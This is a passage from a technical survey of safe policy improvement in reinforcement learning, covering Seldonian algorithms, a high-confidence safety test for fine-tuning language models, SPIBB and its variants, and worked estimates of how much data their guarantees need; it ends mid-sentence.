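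The obvious remedy is to make the test stricter in each round. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) does this for programs that modify themselves. A Gödel machine changes its own code only after proving formally that the change increases its utility. The paper replaces the proof with a statistical test and divides a fixed error budget among all future tests. For example, if round $j$ uses $\delta/(j(j+1))$, the total over infinitely many rounds is exactly $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first round gets 0.025 and the tenth gets 0.00045. Under a normal approximation, the tenth test needs about four times as much data as an ordinary 5% test to get the same margin. The paper's finite demonstration shows that such a system can adopt changes, but the paper says this doesn't establish error rates over a long run.

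### Reusing the test data

Emptying the test set after each improvement throws away useful data. For their experiments, Thomas and colleagues used a variant called Daedalus2, which keeps the test trajectories and reuses them in every later round. It also uses them to decide which listed policy to run next.

Testing a candidate on trajectories from earlier rounds breaks the proof once the policy has changed. If a candidate passes in round one because the test set happens to be too favourable, the algorithm runs the new policy to generate the training data for round two, and uses those data to choose the second candidate. It then tests that candidate partly on the round-one trajectories, which have already influenced the choice. Until the first change, the initial policy generates all the data regardless of the test results, so the proof still holds for the exact bound.

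Thomas and colleagues defend Daedalus2 by arguing that this influence is small. Thomas explains in the dissertation that it passes mainly through a single yes-or-no result, which affects only the policy that collects the next data. The benefit is a test set that grows every round. Thomas and colleagues expect the exact bound to be conservative enough to far outweigh the small bias. That seems plausible, but the bootstrap has no comparable margin, because its error rate is close to 5% even with fresh data. The error budget in *Statistical Gödel Machines* wouldn't fix this, because it requires each test to be valid given everything that happened before.

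### Results in three domains

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithms on a gridworld, mountain car, and a marketing simulator with data from a Fortune 20 company. In the gridworld, which has 16 squares, the agent starts in one corner and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the opposite corner. They used $\delta = 0.05$ throughout and set $\rho_-$ to an estimate of the initial policy's performance.

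In mountain car, the single-round algorithm with the exact bound never changed the policy when given 50 trajectories. With 900, it produced safe improvements, and cross-validation reduced this number to 400. The bootstrap could give an approximate guarantee of improvement with as few as 50. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

Daedalus2 found better policies than the single-round algorithm with the same amount of data. With 200 trajectories in mountain car and either of the approximate bounds, Daedalus2 reached an average performance between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for the single-round algorithm. Daedalus2 collects new data with its improved policies, and these data give tighter bounds on even better policies.

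The algorithms made no errors in the gridworld or marketing tests, and their error rate in mountain car was below 0.6% for every bound, far below the allowed 5%. This is encouraging for Daedalus2, which has no safety proof after its first change. But the initial policies were easy to improve on. In the gridworld, the initial policy's performance was 0.22 and the best policies came close to 1. Most candidates in such a problem are probably well above $\rho_-$, so approving them is not an error. A harder trial would start from a nearly optimal policy. The marketing results also come from only ten runs, and the absence of errors in so few runs is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% per run.

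### Comparison with conservative policy iteration

Thomas and colleagues knew of no earlier algorithms with steadily improving performance except conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, and its successors. Conservative policy iteration runs the current policy to collect data, uses the data to compute a new policy, and then collects more data with the current policy to evaluate the new one. Depending on the result, it either stops or switches to the new policy and starts again. With high probability, every policy in the sequence is better than the one before it.

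This guarantee is stronger than the 2015 algorithm's in one respect. If the current policy is far enough from optimal, conservative policy iteration will, with high probability, find an improvement and adopt it, whereas the 2015 algorithm may return "no solution found" however bad the current policy is. Conservative policy iteration also fixes in advance how much data it needs.

But conservative policy iteration needs an impractical amount of data. The number of trajectories for each evaluation grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ determines how close to optimal the final policy will be, and the published formulas leave out the constants. Thomas and colleagues calculated that the algorithm would need more than the 1,400 trajectories in their plot to change the policy even once in their gridworld. The algorithm also has to restart the environment from chosen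 kinds of states, which a company can't do with its customers. Thomas calls the comparison unfair because Kakade and Langford wanted to show how data needs grow with the size of a problem and didn't intend their algorithm as a practical safety method.

### When the environment changes

Both the exact and approximate tests rely on logged trajectories being representative of what will happen after deployment. Suppose a shop has set $\rho_-$ to 0.50, the performance of its present policy, and a new policy that achieves 0.55 passes the test. A competitor then opens, and every policy's performance falls by a fifth. The new policy now achieves 0.44, which is below $\rho_-$ but still better than the old policy's 0.40. If the competitor attracts mainly the customers the new policy served well, the new policy could also become worse than the old one. More data from before the change wouldn't reveal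 either problem.

An MDP can describe changes within a trajectory, such as a customer losing interest during a visit, but not drift from one trajectory to the next. Thomas points out that repeated improvement can make such drift harder to handle, because Daedalus may settle on a policy that almost always takes the same action in each state. If the environment then changes, the new data contain little information about the other actions. He suggests keeping the policy somewhat random in such environments, though this sacrifices some performance in the meantime. Thomas's publication list includes later work on this problem, such as a 2020 paper on safe improvement in changing MDPs and a 2022 paper on fairness guarantees when the population changes.

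### Seldonian algorithms

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the method from low performance to other kinds of undesirable behaviour. The user supplies a function $g$ that is positive when a solution $\theta$ behaves unacceptably. An algorithm $a$ is Seldonian if

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the data set $D$ is the only random quantity. The name comes from a fictional character. If $\theta$ is a policy and $g(\theta) = \rho_- - \rho(\theta)$, this is the 2015 requirement. The usual design is also the same, with one part of the data for selecting a candidate and the other for a single safety test. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm, like a semi-safe one, relies on a reasonable but false assumption.

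A user can impose several constraints at once, each with its own $\delta$, and test them all on the same data. This doesn't cause the problem that arises when testing several policies, where one false pass is enough for an error. A candidate has to pass the test for every constraint, including any that it violates. If every constraint has $\delta = 0.05$, the probability of returning a solution that violates any of them is at most 5%.

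In one experiment, algorithms predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students from their scores on nine entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian version kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability.

In another experiment, a policy calculated how much insulin a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. The constraint was that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common than it was under the initial one. A standard algorithm whose reward already penalised low blood sugar still often proposed policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The penalty wasn't a substitute for a test, because the standard algorithm relied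 on its own estimates without checking whether they were reliable.

Thomas and colleagues state that the framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user didn't think of beforehand.

### Testing fine-tuned language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the same held-out test to fine-tuning language models. The policy is the language model, the state is a user's prompt, and the action is a complete response. From human comparisons between responses, they train a reward model to score how helpful a response is and a cost model to score how harmful it is. The fine-tuned model should be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost at or below a threshold $\tau$.

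The method sets some prompts aside for the test and fine-tunes a candidate on the rest. During training, it adds a safety margin to the average cost to make the candidate more likely to pass. It then scores the candidate's responses to the held-out prompts and uses a t-test to compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is too high, the method returns "no solution found", and the developer can keep the base model.

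This test is much easier than one on logged trajectories, because the candidate can answer the held-out prompts itself and the analyst doesn't need importance weights. With 4,000 responses and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is only about 2% of the standard deviation of the cost.

Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 training prompts and $\delta = 0.1$. It never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would occur about 4% of the time, so the experiment weakly supports the guarantee. Every candidate passed the test, so the experiment didn't show the test rejecting a bad one.

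They also compared the method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method with the same kind of constraint but no safety margin or held-out test. Using a 3-billion-parameter model, they tried five thresholds from 0 down to −12, once each. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest. As a check that didn't rely on the cost model, they had GPT-4 compare the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's response less harmful for 46 prompts, more harmful for 29, and tied for the rest.

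The guarantee applies to the cost model's average score, which is an imperfect measure of harm to users. An average below the threshold can include some harmful responses, and the cost model still scored between 1% and 3% of responses as unsafe. The cost model may also score a response wrongly, and $\delta$ doesn't account for that error. Its training objective depends only on differences between the costs of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF adds terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these out, so an average cost of zero has no fixed meaning in terms of harm. As printed, their test also compares the average cost with zero instead of $\tau$, which is too lenient when $\tau$ is negative.

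They acknowledge that the guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and in use. This is a strong assumption for a public language model, because users who want a harmful answer can rephrase a request until they get one. A shop's customers have no comparable reason to look for the states where its policy performs worst.

The test can also only accept or reject a finished model. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) objects that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate one that another algorithm trained. A developer who buys a model could run the held-out test on it, but the test wouldn't provide a safer version if the model failed.

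## How can an algorithm promise to do no worse than the policy in use?

The held-out test accepts or rejects a new policy as a whole, even if the log supports the change only for common customer types. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call this a major limitation of the earlier methods. They look for a policy that departs from the baseline only where the model is accurate or the gain is large. Finding one requires comparing the new policy and the baseline in the same model.

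### One model governs both policies

A common model-based test accepts a new policy $\pi$ over the baseline $\pi_b$ if its worst performance over the ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ is at least as good as the baseline's best:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \rho(\pi, P) \;\ge\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \rho(\pi_b, P).$$

The test can evaluate the two policies under different models, although only one model can be true. In the earlier example, the new policy was better by 0.10 in both models, but the test compares the new policy's worst result, 0.40, with the baseline's best, 0.70, and rejects the new policy. The baseline would also fail if compared with itself, because its worst result is lower than its best.

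Petrik and colleagues give an example in which the uncertainty lies in a single state. In the shop, suppose the new policy shows a different advertisement on the first page, which is certain to bring in 1 dollar more per customer. Both policies then treat the customer identically at checkout, which is worth either 10 or −10 dollars, depending on the model. The new policy earns 11 or −9 dollars and the baseline 10 or −10. The test compares the new policy's worst result, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, and rejects the new policy, even though it earns 1 dollar more in either model.

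The uncertainty cancels completely only if both policies reach the uncertain state equally often. If 90% of customers reached checkout under the baseline and 100% under the new policy, the baseline would earn 9 or −9 dollars. The gain would be 2 dollars in one model and nothing in the other.

### Maximising the worst-case difference

The criterion that Petrik and colleagues propose takes the worst case of the difference:

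$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \big\{ \rho(\pi, P) - \rho(\pi_b, P) \big\}.$$

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* scores each policy by its smallest improvement over the baseline across all models in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and chooses the policy with the highest score. The baseline scores zero, so the best score is never negative. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains the true model, which it does with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy performs at least as well as the baseline, with no tolerance for a small loss.

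There is also a bound on how far the solution can fall short of the optimal policy. It depends on the average model error in the states that the optimal and baseline policies visit. For a policy that is optimal in the estimated model, the bound depends on the largest error at any state-action pair, including pairs that neither the optimal nor the baseline policy would reach.

The best policy may need to randomise, even if the ambiguity set is rectangular by state-action pair, a case in which ordinary robust planning always has a deterministic solution. In the example that Petrik and colleagues use to prove this, the baseline takes a first action that is worth 2 in one model and 1 in the other. A better follow-up decision would raise the value in the first model to 3 but make no difference in the second. A different first action would be worth 2 in both models. Each change gains 1 over the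 baseline in one model and 0 in the other, so neither guarantees an improvement alone, but tossing a coin between them guarantees an average gain of 0.5.

The problem is NP-hard, and so is finding the worst-case difference for one fixed policy. The example with 90% of customers at checkout helps explain why. To make the difference small, the adversary should make values low in states that the new policy visits more often and high in states that the baseline visits more often. But which policy visits a state more often depends on the transition probabilities elsewhere, which the adversary also chooses, so it can't work through the states one at a time, as it can when it only has to lower one policy's performance.

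The problem becomes easy when the analyst knows the transition probabilities of every action that the baseline takes. The baseline's performance is then a fixed number, so the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. Petrik and colleagues approximate the general problem by setting the model error to zero for the baseline's actions and solving the resulting robust MDP. They argue that the log usually contains plenty of data on those actions, and that errors in their estimated transition probabilities tend to affect the baseline and the new policy alike.

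The approximation was tested on a grid that represents customers of an online system and on a battery that buys and sells energy. In the battery problem the physics is known, so the analyst only needs to estimate transitions between 10 price levels instead of for 1,000 state-action pairs. The baseline there came from a simplified version with three price levels. The approximation gave the best results in most cases. Its advantage was largest with few samples, where optimising the estimated model could produce a policy much worse than the baseline. These results are averages over 40 runs for the grid and only five for the battery, so they don't show how often a new policy did worse than the baseline.

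The approximation also loses the guarantee, because the true model may lie outside the reduced set. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes add that if the baseline takes every action with some probability, the approximation sets all the errors to zero and so ignores the uncertainty. A separate safety test would restore the guarantee, but they report that the test failed every time in their experiments.

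### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

The method that Laroche and colleagues developed instead is called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. (The name has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap.) It has four steps:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the log.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ observations, where the user chooses the threshold $N_\wedge$.
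3. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the observed frequencies.
4. Find the policy that performs best in this estimated model among those that give every marked pair the same probability as the baseline does.

The last step takes only slightly longer than ordinary planning. The algorithm evaluates the current policy in the estimated model, improves it in each state, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The table shows one improvement in a state with four actions, using an example from the paper. The last column shows a variant that may reduce the probability of a marked action but not increase it.

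| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough data? | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An ordinary search would always take action 4, which has the highest estimate. SPIBB leaves action 4's probability at 0.2 because its estimate rests on too few observations, and moves the combined 0.7 of the two well-observed actions to the one with the higher estimate. This addresses the optimizer's curse because a high estimate that is due to chance can no longer raise the probability of a rarely observed action.

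### The theorem and its tolerance

Write $\hat P$ for the estimated model, $P^*$ for the true one and $\pi$ for the policy that SPIBB returns. The theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\rho(\pi, P^*) \;\ge\; \rho(\pi_b, P^*) - \zeta,$$

where

$$\zeta = \frac{4 V_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge} \ln \frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big\{ \rho(\pi, \hat P) - \rho(\pi_b, \hat P) \big\}.$$

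The square root is the $L_1$ radius from robust planning with $N_\wedge$ observations, except for an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm that covers errors in the rewards. $V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the size of any return, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for error building up over many steps. The factor 4 comes from evaluating two policies in the estimated model, each with an error of up to twice the radius times $V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 2 would be enough but haven't proved it.

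The term in braces is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. It is never negative, because the baseline is one of the policies that SPIBB may choose. If it exceeds the first term, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real gain.

Unlike the smallest count in earlier bounds, $N_\wedge$ is a setting that the user chooses. A bound for the policy that is optimal in the estimated model depends on the state-action pair with the fewest observations, which often has none. SPIBB can ignore rarely observed pairs because it copies the baseline on them. The proof treats a well-observed action and any copied actions that follow it, up to the next free choice, as one compound action. The log contains at least $N_\wedge$ examples of each compound action, including the results of the copied actions. This argument requires the baseline to have generated the log, because otherwise the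 copied stretches in the log would not resemble those of the new policy.

The theorem that Laroche and colleagues prove is better read as a frequentist guarantee, because it uses no prior and its probability comes from an inequality about random data. They start from a percentile criterion over a posterior, however, and describe their bounds as Bayesian.

Whether the guarantee is useful depends on the threshold. With 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.05$ and returns between 0 and 1, a threshold of 20 makes the first term of $\zeta$ about 128, but no policy can be worse than another by more than 1. The experiments below mostly used thresholds of this size, so they are evidence about the method of copying the baseline, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them.

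### Tests in the worst runs

Laroche and colleagues first used a 25-square grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. The agent moves in the intended direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips sideways or backwards. The baseline's performance was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. They generated 100,000 logs for each log size, trained a policy on each log with every method, and computed the policy's true performance. They report the mean and the average over the worst 1% of runs, which is a CVaR over random data sets instead of models drawn from a posterior.

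Optimising the estimated model improved on the baseline on average but was disastrous in the worst runs, sometimes even with very large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log might contain them only once or twice. This led to errors in the estimated model, and the search selected policies that looked good because of those errors.

Robust planning did even worse on average. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful and the reward was reliably zero, and did not head for the goal. The safety test would have rejected all of these policies and kept the baseline, as it did whenever there were fewer than 50,000 trajectories, so the published curves show robust planning without the test.

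The reward-adjusted method, which Petrik and colleagues had also proposed, subtracts a penalty of $\kappa/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ from each reward, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of observations. The theoretical value of $\kappa$ was about 100, but in the grid the method worked well only near $\kappa = 0.003$. At 0.004 it avoided the goal, and at 0.002 it behaved almost as if there were no penalty. With the best setting it tied with the SPIBB variant for the best mean performance, but some runs with small logs were still catastrophic.

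SPIBB did at least as well as the baseline in the worst 1% of runs, except for slight losses with a low threshold and only 10 trajectories. The variant did better than SPIBB, although it has no safety proof. It probably did better because a sensible baseline seldom takes bad actions, so it is usually right to remove probability from an action that is both rare and apparently bad.

The trajectory-based method was nearly safe in the worst runs, but it needed more data to improve. The comparison provides little evidence about the 2015 guarantee, though. The 2015 algorithm tests one candidate, whereas Laroche and colleagues computed bounds for eleven mixtures of a new policy and the baseline on the same test data and returned the one with the highest bound. They also found that $\delta = 0.9$, a confidence of only 10%, gave the best compromise between mean performance and safety.

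A repeat of the grid experiment used logs from a policy that chose actions at random, which breaks the assumption that the baseline generated the data. Both versions of SPIBB still did clearly better than their competitors, but they were not completely safe with up to 20 trajectories and thresholds up to 10. The variant also lost its advantage, as expected if that advantage had come from the baseline choosing good actions.

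In a second set of experiments, the MDP itself was random and the baseline's quality varied. When the baseline was bad, simply optimising the estimated model did well both on average and in the worst runs, while SPIBB was too cautious if data were scarce. With a baseline 90% of the way from random to optimal behaviour, only the SPIBB methods counted as safe in the worst 1% of runs. "Safe" here allows some loss, since Laroche and colleagues still consider a score of −0.5 good, which means losing half the gap between the baseline and the optimum. If random behaviour earned 0 and the optimum 1, that would be a fall from 0.90 to 0.85. They point out that the theorem allows for such a loss, but at these thresholds it would allow for any loss.

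A third test had too many states to count. The task was to steer a simulated helicopter towards a target by choosing among nine combinations of thrust. A neural network estimated the values, and each state-action pair received a pseudo-count, which summed over logged transitions with the same action and gave more weight to those from nearby states. Over 300 runs, standard deep Q-learning without SPIBB did much worse than the baseline. SPIBB improved the mean with any threshold of 1 or more, and the average of the worst 10% of runs with thresholds of 8 or more. The theorem doesn't cover pseudo-counts, whose quality depends on whether nearby states behave alike.

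### A budget in place of a threshold

A threshold treats an action with 19 observations completely differently from one with 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget for change. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows any policy that satisfies

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

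where $e(s,a)$ measures the uncertainty about a pair and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. One of their two measures, based on the uncertainty about an action's value, is

$$e_Q(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)} \ln \frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}}.$$

Suppose there are again 25 states and 4 actions, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The baseline always shows advertisement A, which has 10,000 observations. The new policy could switch completely to another advertisement with 10,000 observations, but it could move only 0.22 of the probability to one with 100 observations, or 0.11 to one with 20. SPIBB is the special case in which the error is infinite when the number of observations is below the threshold and $\varepsilon/2$ when it is above.

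The faster of two algorithms uses the error budget by moving probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action that offers the largest gain per unit of error. It repeats this until the budget runs out or only the best action is left to take from. An exact version solves a linear program in every state, which gives similar results but takes much longer to run. Nadjahi and colleagues report that Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB in both average performance and safety.

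### The gap in the proof and its repair

Nadjahi and colleagues offered two guarantees. The first applies only to advantageous policies, whose actions in every state are, on average, at least as good as the baseline's according to the baseline's estimated values. Their algorithms produce such policies if they stop after one round of improvement. The second guarantee covers the full algorithms but assumes that, when the baseline chooses the actions, the average uncertainty at the next state-action pair is at most $\kappa$ times the uncertainty at the current one, for some constant $\kappa$ below $1/\gamma$. It uses the other measure of uncertainty, which is based on transition probabilities and also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$.

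*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that very simple MDPs violate this assumption. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to either of two final states with equal probability. After 100 visits to the first state, each final state has had about 50, so the uncertainty there is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times as large as at the first state. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the assumption only allows a factor below 1.053. With $n$ final states the factor is at least $\sqrt n$, so a counterexample exists for every discount factor above zero. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random MDPs used in the earlier experiments. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and data set that satisfied the assumption at every state-action pair.

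This undermines the proof, but it doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB produces bad policies. The counterexample has only one action, so no policy can be worse than any other.

The first guarantee needed a correction as well. Its proof applied Hoeffding's inequality to the baseline's value in the estimated model, and Scholl and colleagues know of no way to justify this, because that value isn't an average of independent observations. They replace it with the plain average of the returns that followed each logged visit to a pair, written $\hat Q(s,a)$ below. Their algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, adds the requirement that the new policy be advantageous according to these averages. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its value in every state is at least the baseline's minus

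$$\frac{\varepsilon\, G_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $G_{\max}$ limits the size of any return.

The proof is short. The difference in performance between the two policies is a sum over the states that the new policy visits, with each state contributing

$$\sum_a Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)\,\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big),$$

where $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is the true value of taking action $a$ once and then following the baseline. With $\hat Q$ in place of $Q^{\pi_b}$, this contribution is at least zero, because the policy is advantageous. The error from using $\hat Q$ is at most $\varepsilon\, G_{\max}$, because of the budget. Adding up the discounted steps gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The returns behind each average have to be independent, which rules out simply using every return in the log, since returns that start at different points of one trajectory share rewards.

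The corrected algorithm performed almost as well as the original in experiments with 10,000 runs per method. A third version, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, performed best in the SPIBB family. Like the earlier variant of SPIBB, it has no proof of safety.

Scholl and colleagues also compared methods that restrict the policy, such as SPIBB, with methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, such as the reward-adjusted method. They tested them on a simulated river with 25 positions, where a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. The baseline policy scored 29.8 and the optimal policy 43.1. The reward-adjusted method had the best mean score, while the methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs. Results on the random MDPs were similar, except that with plenty of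 data a method that penalises variance also did best in the worst runs.

Scholl and colleagues tuned all these methods for performance. For the soft methods, they set $\delta$ to 1, which means a confidence of zero, and $\varepsilon$ to between 0.5 and 2. In the river, where returns lie between 0 and 80, the corrected theorem with $\varepsilon = 1$ would allow a loss of 800. So the soft methods, like SPIBB, performed well at settings where their theorems give no useful guarantee.

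### When nobody has written the baseline down

To copy the baseline, an algorithm needs to know the baseline's action probabilities. A clinic has a log of what its doctors did but doesn't know these probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates them by counting how often each action occurs in each state in the log. In states that never occur in the log, all actions get the same probability. SPIBB then runs with this estimate in place of the baseline.

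Their theorem applies to any algorithm that has a guarantee with tolerance $\zeta$ and failure probability $\delta$ for a known baseline. With the estimate, the failure probability rises to $\delta + 2\delta'$ and the tolerance to

$$\zeta + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ limits the size of a reward, $N$ is the number of trajectories and the user chooses $\delta'$. The added term covers the difference in performance between the true baseline and the estimated one. With 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta' = 0.025$, rewards of at most 1 and 10,000 trajectories, it is about 5, on a scale where returns can reach 20.

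The proof is less rigorous than the formula suggests. It applies the original guarantee as if the estimated baseline had generated the log. The justification is that the estimated baseline makes the log more likely than the true baseline does, but the estimate depends on the same random data that the guarantee is about. The theorem also relies on the original guarantee being valid, so Scholl and colleagues' correction matters here for Soft-SPIBB too.

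In experiments on random MDPs and a task with continuous states, Simão and colleagues found that the method performed almost as well with an estimated baseline as with a known one, and still far better than its competitors. But the counts estimate the behaviour policy that generated the data, so if a clinic has recently changed its dosing rule, the method only protects patients against doing worse than under the old rule.

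## How much data do the guarantees need?

SPIBB's theorem allows a loss that shrinks as the user raises the threshold $N_\wedge$. Write $\zeta_0$ for the allowed loss before the analyst subtracts the gain that the estimated model predicts. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, solve the theorem's formula for the threshold:

$$N_\wedge = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta_0^2\,(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

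With 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, returns of at most 1, $\delta = 0.05$ and an allowed loss of 0.1, the fraction is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 25.6. SPIBB therefore needs about 33 million observations of every state-action pair whose probability it can change. The largest logs in Laroche and colleagues' experiments on a 25-square grid had 10,000 trajectories. If a pair occurred once per trajectory, 33 million observations would require 3,300 times as many trajectories.

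A predicted gain slightly reduces the amount of data needed. If the estimated model predicts an improvement of 0.2, the full difference between the baseline and the optimum in that grid, 8.2 million observations per pair are enough to rule out a loss.

### The thresholds in published experiments

Experiments with SPIBB use smaller thresholds. Laroche and colleagues tried values from 5 to 100 in the grid. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) used 200 and 1,000, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) used 3 and 7. The table gives the loss the original formula allows at some of these thresholds, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

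| Experiment | States | Threshold | Allowed loss, in multiples of the largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues, grid | 25 | 5 | 256 |
| Laroche and colleagues, grid | 25 | 100 | 57 |
| Engelen and colleagues, grid | 25 | 200 | 40 |
| Galesloot and colleagues, river | 26 | 7 | 220 |
| Galesloot and colleagues, frozen lake | 64 | 3 | 478 |

All these losses exceed any possible difference between two policies, so the theorem guarantees nothing, just as at a threshold of 20. In the grid, the allowed loss doesn't fall to 1 until there are about 330,000 observations per state-action pair.

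A rough calculation suggests why SPIBB still did so well in the grid with a threshold of 20. Neighbouring squares differ in value by about 0.05, so with 20 observations of an action, the estimated average value of the next square has a standard error of less than 0.01. The theorem allows for an error of 1.6 in the same estimate, because it has to cover MDPs in which each unit of misplaced probability shifts the estimate by a full return. It then multiplies this error by 80 to account for many steps and two policies.

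Mistakes do more damage in some real problems than in the grid. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of ending a trajectory with a return of zero, and a policy takes it ten times per trajectory. Almost 10% of trajectories would then end this way, but 20 observations of the action would have an 82% chance of including no such event. With 100 such state-action pairs, the analyst needs about 760 observations of each to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once for every pair. Safety in such a problem probably requires far more data than the usual thresholds, but far less than 33 million observations.

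### Horizon, states and confidence

The horizon has the largest effect. The formula squares $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter, here 20. The requirement falls to 8.2 million observations per pair with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rises to 820 million with $\gamma = 0.99$.

These figures assume that returns stay below 1, as they do when a trajectory has a single reward at the end. If a shop can earn up to 1 at every step, returns can reach 20, and keeping the allowed loss at 0.1 would take 13 billion observations per pair. But a shop with returns on that scale might well accept a loss of 2, which brings the number back to 33 million.

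As in robust planning, the number of states affects the data requirement far more than the confidence level does. About 22 million of the 33 million observations come from the term $2^{|S|}$, which covers every group of next states. Each additional state adds almost 0.9 million observations per pair, so the requirement grows roughly in proportion to their number.

One drawback of copying the baseline is a higher threshold. Laroche and colleagues give a threshold of 8.2 million for simply optimising the estimated model, a quarter of SPIBB's. But every state-action pair has to reach that threshold, including actions the baseline hardly ever takes. The two thresholds would be equal if the constant in SPIBB's bound could be halved, as Laroche and colleagues suspect.

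### Long trajectories instead of many states

Lower bounds computed from reweighted trajectories depend on trajectory length rather than the number of states. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Guo and coauthors that the data these methods need can grow exponentially with the horizon.

The earlier example with two actions per step shows how fast the data requirement grows with trajectory length. The behaviour policy takes each action half the time, and every return is 1. The table gives the number of trajectories needed to shrink the margin of a 95% t-test to 0.1. The numbers for long trajectories are too low, because the normal approximation is poor when a few large weights dominate.

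| Steps per trajectory | New policy takes A 60% of the time | New policy takes A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130 | 38,000 |
| 20 | 320 | 5.4 million |
| 50 | 1,700 | 15 trillion |

Each step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.04 in the first case and by 1.64 in the second, so the amount of data needed depends on how far the new policy departs from the old one as well as on trajectory length. An analyst making a small change can use long trajectories, even with a huge number of states. For a large change over 50 steps, reweighting needs too much data to be practical, and a model with few states is the better choice even though it needs 33 million observations per pair.

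### Splitting a transition into yes-or-no questions

Wienhöft and colleagues aim to reduce the term $2^{|S|}$. Suppose that after seeing an advertisement, 30 of 100 customers add a product, 50 keep browsing and 20 leave. The same data can be described by asking first whether a customer adds a product (yes for 30 of 100) and, if not, whether the customer keeps browsing (yes for 50 of the other 70). Multiplying the proportions for each sequence of answers gives the original frequencies, for example $0.7 \times 50/70 = 0.5$ for browsing.

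Doing this everywhere turns the MDP into one where each state-action pair has at most two possible next states. The intermediate states between questions offer only one action, bring no reward and cause no discounting, so every policy performs exactly as it did before. With two outcomes there are only $2^2$ groups to cover instead of $2^{|S|}$. The new MDP has more states, up to $|S|^2|A|$, but their number enters only through a logarithm:

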